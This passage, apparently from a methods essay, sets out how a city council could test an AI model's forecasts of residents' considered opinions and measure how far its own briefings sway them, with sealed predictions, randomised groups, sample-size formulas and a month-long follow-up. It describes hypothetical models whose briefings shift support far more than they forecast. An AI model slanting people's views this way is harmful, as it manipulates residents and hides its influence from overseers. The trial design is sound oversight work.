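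Old polls avoid this problem, but their results may be in the model's training data, and the facts may have changed since. *DeliberationBench* left out many proposals for this reason, including those on immigration, even though its most recent poll was from 2023. The council could look for an old poll with unpublished results, but it will usually need a new one, with sealed predictions and a careful record of AI use.

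### Averages and individuals

Wali and Tayyab's human average of −0.21 averages out much larger changes in both directions. The typical participant's answer moved by 2.09 points on each hostility item. Some of that is inconsistency, since people often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Still, a model could predict the average perfectly without being able to predict who would change.

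Goyal and colleagues measured how much deliberation changes the order of participants when they are ranked from most to least favourable on a question. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of participants keeps its order and falls as more pairs swap. In their two online polls, τ was lower among people who deliberated than in the control group on 97% and 93% of the questions. Deliberation therefore changed the order more than answering the survey twice did, even on questions where the average opinion barely moved.

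Correctly predicting the final level of support in a poll does not show that a model can predict any one resident's view. The council needs each participant's initial and final answers, linked to the model's prediction about that person. Published results often give only group averages, which is another reason to run a new poll.

Participants who discuss the charge together also influence one another, so their answers are not independent. If n participants are divided into groups of size m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. For 526 participants in groups of 13, even a correlation of 0.05 reduces it to about 330. The council should therefore recruit more people than it would if residents reflected alone, and use more groups rather than larger ones.

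## A combined trial and how to read its results

Each control addresses only some of the confusions that could explain a high hit rate. In the table, "removed" means the control keeps the confusion from affecting the model's hit rate, "measured" means it estimates the confusion's size, and a dash means it does neither. "Better teaching" is the part of content influence that comes from informing readers rather than steering them. A "shared opinion" is a single leaning that influences both the forecast and the briefing.

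| Confusion | Sealed prediction | Assigned forecast | Human comparison briefing | Hidden authorship | Adversarial briefing | Held-out reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered predictions | Removed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Disclosure influence | Removed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Readers' view of the author | – | – | – | Removed | – | Removed |
| Content influence | – | Partly measured | Measured | – | Measured | Removed |
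| Better teaching | – | – | – | – | Partly measured | Removed |
| Leaked results | Removed if outcomes are new | – | – | – | – | – |
| Shared opinion | – | – | Measured | – | Measured if the opponents are people | Removed |

Some of these entries need qualifying. Sealing the prediction removes disclosure influence only if residents don't know it exists. An assigned forecast measures only the influence that comes from the author knowing a forecast. A human comparison briefing measures steering and teaching together, so the council needs a factual quiz to help separate them. An adversarial briefing gives some further evidence, because residents who have heard each side check the other's claims should know most of what a good teacher would have told them.

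Held-out reflection removes the most of the model's influence, but it doesn't measure how the model affects its readers. It also doesn't prevent leakage, which is a risk with old deliberative polls because the model may have seen their results in training.

### The smallest designs that work

The council needs only one group of residents to test for foresight, because it can score the model's predictions and the persistence baseline on the same people. It seals the model's predictions of what each resident will endorse after reading a competent human briefing, has the residents read one, and compares the model's hit rate with the baseline's.

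The model has to make a separate prediction for each kind of briefing. Otherwise a low score might only mean that the model had forecast the effect of its own text. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct about conditions that can occur from those that are correct about conditions that never occur. Nobody can check a forecast about a briefing that no one reads, so each briefing the council wants a forecast for needs its own group of readers.

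To also measure influence, the council adds a second group that reads the model's briefing, and assigns residents to the two groups at random. Each resident now has two sealed forecasts, one for each briefing. To measure foresight, the council scores the human-briefing forecast among residents who read the human briefing. To measure content influence, it should score that same forecast in both groups, because using a different forecast for each group could create a difference in hit rates that looks like an effect of the text. It should also compare the level of support in the two groups, because support can differ even when the hit rates are the same.

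Sealing and blinding can't replace the second group. Suppose a developer uses both, but everyone reads the model's briefing, and the hit rate is 80% against a baseline of 60%. The 20-point difference could come entirely from foresight, entirely from content influence, or from any mixture of the two. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the total.

### The full trial, step by step

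A council with more money could run a trial that also measures disclosure influence and helps explain any content influence it finds:

1. The council chooses five questions, such as the congestion charge and a new tram line, and publishes the reflection process and scoring rules.
2. Residents give their initial opinions.
3. For each resident and question, the model gives a probability of support under each kind of briefing, both at the end of the process and a month later. The council seals them all.
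4. The authors write the briefings. The model sees neither its forecasts nor any facts about the residents. Several human authors work to the same commission without AI, and real opponents write the adversarial briefings.
5. A computer randomly assigns each resident to the model's briefings, the human ones, the adversarial ones or written instructions for reflecting alone. The council hides who wrote what.
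6. A smaller group, also chosen at random, reads the model's briefings and sees its predictions.
7. Residents reflect and give their final answers. Then they take a factual quiz and guess who wrote their briefing.
8. A month later, residents answer the original questions again, and the council then explains what each group read.

The trial leaves out assigned forecasts because the author in step 4 has no forecast to respond to. A council that plans to show the model its forecasts in ordinary use should add assigned forecasts to the trial.

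Waiting a month to explain the trial raises an ethical problem, since some residents may spend that month holding opinions they got from a slanted briefing. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two 2025 studies of political chatbots partly addressed this problem by randomising which side the chatbot argued for, so that the experiments would not shift opinion overall. The council can't do that, because it doesn't know in advance which way the model's briefing leans. It should at least avoid running the trial just before a vote on any of the questions.

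### How much of a shift lasts

The same two studies show why the second measurement matters. In one, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports an immediate shift of around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

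Lin and colleagues questioned the Americans again more than a month later and estimated that 34% of the change in candidate preference remained (95% confidence interval 23% to 44%). About 16% of participants didn't return. If all of them had gone back to their original opinions, the figure would be 25%. In the other study, on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In their later debate experiments, only about 14% remained after five to ten months.

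The 34% comes from a regression of each person's change at follow-up on their immediate change. When Lin and colleagues instead compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups at follow-up, 26% of the original effect remained, which was not significantly different from zero. They prefer the regression because it is more sensitive. In 400 simulated scenarios, it detected the lasting effect in 339, and the group comparison detected it in 163. But the regression is correlational, as they acknowledge, and by design it misses an effect that appears only later. The council wants to know what the briefing caused, so it should compare the randomly assigned groups and recruit enough people to make that comparison informative.

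If a third of the 14 points of content influence lasts, the gap after a month is about 4.7 points. This estimate is rough because the chatbots had instructions to persuade and the studies measured attitudes rather than hit rates. Which gap matters more depends on when residents will act on their opinions. If the vote is a month away, the council should include that month in how it defines the reflection process and treat the later answer as the considered one.

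### How many residents it takes

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group to tell two proportions apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For hit rates of 66% and 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.2244 + 0.16) / 0.0196, or about 154 residents per group. For 80% and 84%, which differ by the 4 points of disclosure influence in the original example, it gives about 1,440 per group. A variant in *Statistical primer* gives nearly the same sizes, 157 and 1,447.

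The sample size for foresight is calculated differently because the council scores the model and the baseline on the same residents. The two forecasts differ only for residents who the model predicts will switch sides. If s is the share predicted to switch and d is the model's lead over the baseline, the trial needs roughly 7.85 × (s − d²) / d² residents. In the earlier example, the model predicted that 30% of residents would switch and beat the baseline by 6 points, so the trial would need about 650 residents. A trial with 154 people per group could therefore detect the model's influence but would probably miss its foresight.

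Asking several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to be related. With q questions per person, the council needs

n × [1 + (q − 1)ρ] / q

people per group, where ρ is the correlation between hits on different questions by the same person. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* applies the same adjustment to children whom researchers measured 13 times each, with a correlation of 0.57. Its calculation implies 442 children per group with one measurement each. Thirteen measurements reduce that to 267, while ignoring the correlation would have suggested 34.

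The table assumes five questions, a correlation of 0.2, and the same kind of briefing for all of a resident's questions.

| What the council wants to detect | One question | Five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content influence: 66% against 80% | 154 per group | 56 per group |
| Disclosure influence: 80% against 84% | 1,440 per group | 520 per group |
| Foresight: 6 points above the baseline | 650 in one group | 235 in one group |
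| Content influence after a month: 66% against 70.7% | 1,560 per group | 560 per group |

The follow-up determines the size of the main groups. If 16% of residents drop out, the council must recruit about 670 per group to have 560 left. The group that sees the predictions can be smaller, because the council compares it with a model-briefed group of 670. About 410 residents in that smaller group would be enough to detect a 4-point rise, bringing the whole trial to roughly 3,100. With only 200 in that group, the smallest rise the trial could detect would be about 5 points. If the council has three equally important comparisons, it should divide the 5% significance level by three, which increases every group size by about a third.

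Detecting an influence is also easier than estimating its size, a distinction Naqvi and colleagues emphasise. With 154 residents per group and one question, the 95% confidence interval around a 14-point difference runs from about 4 to 24 points. Narrowing it to 5 points either side takes about 590 residents per group. The council should also ask about different topics, because a briefing may be slanted on one issue and fair on another, and asking more people about the congestion charge won't show whether it is slanted on other issues.

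### Four patterns of results

The table gives hypothetical results for four models, each with a persistence baseline of 60% among readers of the human briefing. Each hit rate uses the model's forecast for that briefing. The last two columns compare support among readers of the model's briefing with support among readers of the human briefing.

| Pattern | Hit rate, human briefing | Hit rate, model's briefing | Predicted gap in support | Actual gap in support |
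|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate in every group | 74% | 75% | 2 points | 1 point |
| Accurate only with its own briefing | 61% | 80% | 3 points | 18 points |
| Accurate about the differences | 61% | 62% | 17 points | 18 points |
| Accurate nowhere but persuasive | 59% | 60% | 2 points | 20 points |

If the model is accurate in every group, that is the best evidence of foresight, especially if the adversarial and self-guided groups give similar hit rates. But hit rates alone don't show that the model's briefing is harmless. A model could get 74% and 75% even if its briefing added 20 points of support, as long as it predicted that increase. The council can accept such a model as a forecaster and still choose a different author for the briefing.

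*Accurate only with its own briefing.* Almost all of the model's accuracy comes from the text it wrote, so the council shouldn't use its forecasts as evidence of what residents would think after hearing from anyone else. The model also failed to anticipate its own effect, since it predicted a gap of 3 points. Before calling this manipulation, the council should check the quiz and the adversarial group for signs that the human briefing left out something important.

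*Accurate about the differences.* This model is poor at predicting which residents will change their minds, but it accurately predicts how much more support its briefing will produce than the human one. It might forecast 62% support with the human briefing and 79% with its own when the true figures are 50% and 68%. The forecast difference of 17 points is close to the true 18 because the errors in the two groups nearly cancel. The council could use such a model to check draft briefings for slant before anyone reads them, but a campaign could also use it to find the most slanted draft.

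Accuracy in predicting people's answers is a poor guide to this ability. Li and Ji ranked countries by how well models predicted individual answers and by how well they predicted the effects of the climate interventions. The correlation between the two errors was only 0.10, and for one model, the two top-ten lists shared only three countries. When the predicted gap is wrong, the council should record how it is wrong. Wali and Tayyab use "overshoot" for a change that is in the right direction but too large, "reversal" for a change in the wrong direction, and "rigidity" for almost no change.

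*Accurate nowhere but persuasive.* This model's briefing produces 20 points more support than the human one, although the model forecast a gap of only 2. A trial that reported only hit rates would miss this effect and make the model look useless but safe. A model can produce persuasive arguments without knowing whom they will persuade. In the 2026 debate experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's assigned position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different types of human persuader. Nobody asked the AI to predict who would switch. The council should keep such a model away from both jobs, since its forecasts give little warning of how far its briefings shift opinion.

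Real results will rarely fit one row exactly, and a model may show different patterns on different questions. The council should compare the patterns at the end of the process with those a month later. A model that was accurate only with its own briefing may lose that accuracy as the effect of the briefing fades.

### If no briefing is neutral

A critic could accept all of this and still object that no group in the trial shows what residents truly think on reflection. Every briefing leaves out some facts, and even instructions for reflecting alone direct attention to some things over others. On this view, the council has no reason to treat the human-briefed group as the standard for measuring the model's influence.

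The premise that complete neutrality is impossible is hard to deny. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that it is unattainable in theory and in practice, but also that approximating it is worthwhile, and proposes eight ways to do so. *DeliberationBench* acknowledges a similar limit in the expert-written material used in deliberative polls.

But the trial can measure both foresight and content influence even if a briefing is slanted. Foresight is how accurately the model forecasts what people will endorse after a stated process, and that process can include reading a slanted briefing. Content influence is the difference in endorsement between two such processes. If the human briefing is the slanted one, the 14-point difference remains, and the council has only misjudged which author's slant caused it.

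The objection is stronger when the council wants to use one group's answer as the residents' considered view. The best reply is that agreement between independent sources is evidence. Suppose support is 55% after the model's briefing, 57% after the human one, 56% after the adversarial one and 54% after residents reflect alone. Any slants would then have to be small or happen to point the same way by similar amounts. This makes it more reasonable to put considered support at around 55% than it would be with one source, and more independent sources would strengthen the case.

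How much they strengthen it depends on how independent they are. Suppose that briefings' slants vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that any two slants have a correlation of r. The average of k sources then has a standard deviation of

8 × √{[1 + (k − 1)r] / k}

With four fully independent sources, this is 4 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 6.3 points, and adding more sources can't bring it below 5.7. The six models in *DeliberationBench* had such similar effects on opinion that a council shouldn't count six AI briefings as six independent sources. Human authors can have the same problem if they read the same newspapers or rely on the same official traffic forecast.

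Even the formula assumes that the slants average out to zero, and no experiment can check this. If everyone in the city takes for granted that road space belongs to cars, every briefing may leave out the same alternative, and that shared omission will lead all four groups to agree. Agreement therefore shows that the result doesn't depend much on which of these sources residents used, but residents might still change their view after hearing something that none of the sources mentioned.

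The reply also doesn't help when the groups disagree. If support is 50% after the human briefing, 58% after the adversarial one and 70% after the model's, their average would be a number that no process produced. The council would have to choose between the processes on other grounds, such as whether each side had a fair chance to be heard. People can reject those grounds too. *DeliberationBench* notes that deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democratic traditions and may assume a standard of desirable influence that communitarian or Confucian traditions don't share. If the grounds are disputed, the council should publish all three figures and describe the process behind each.
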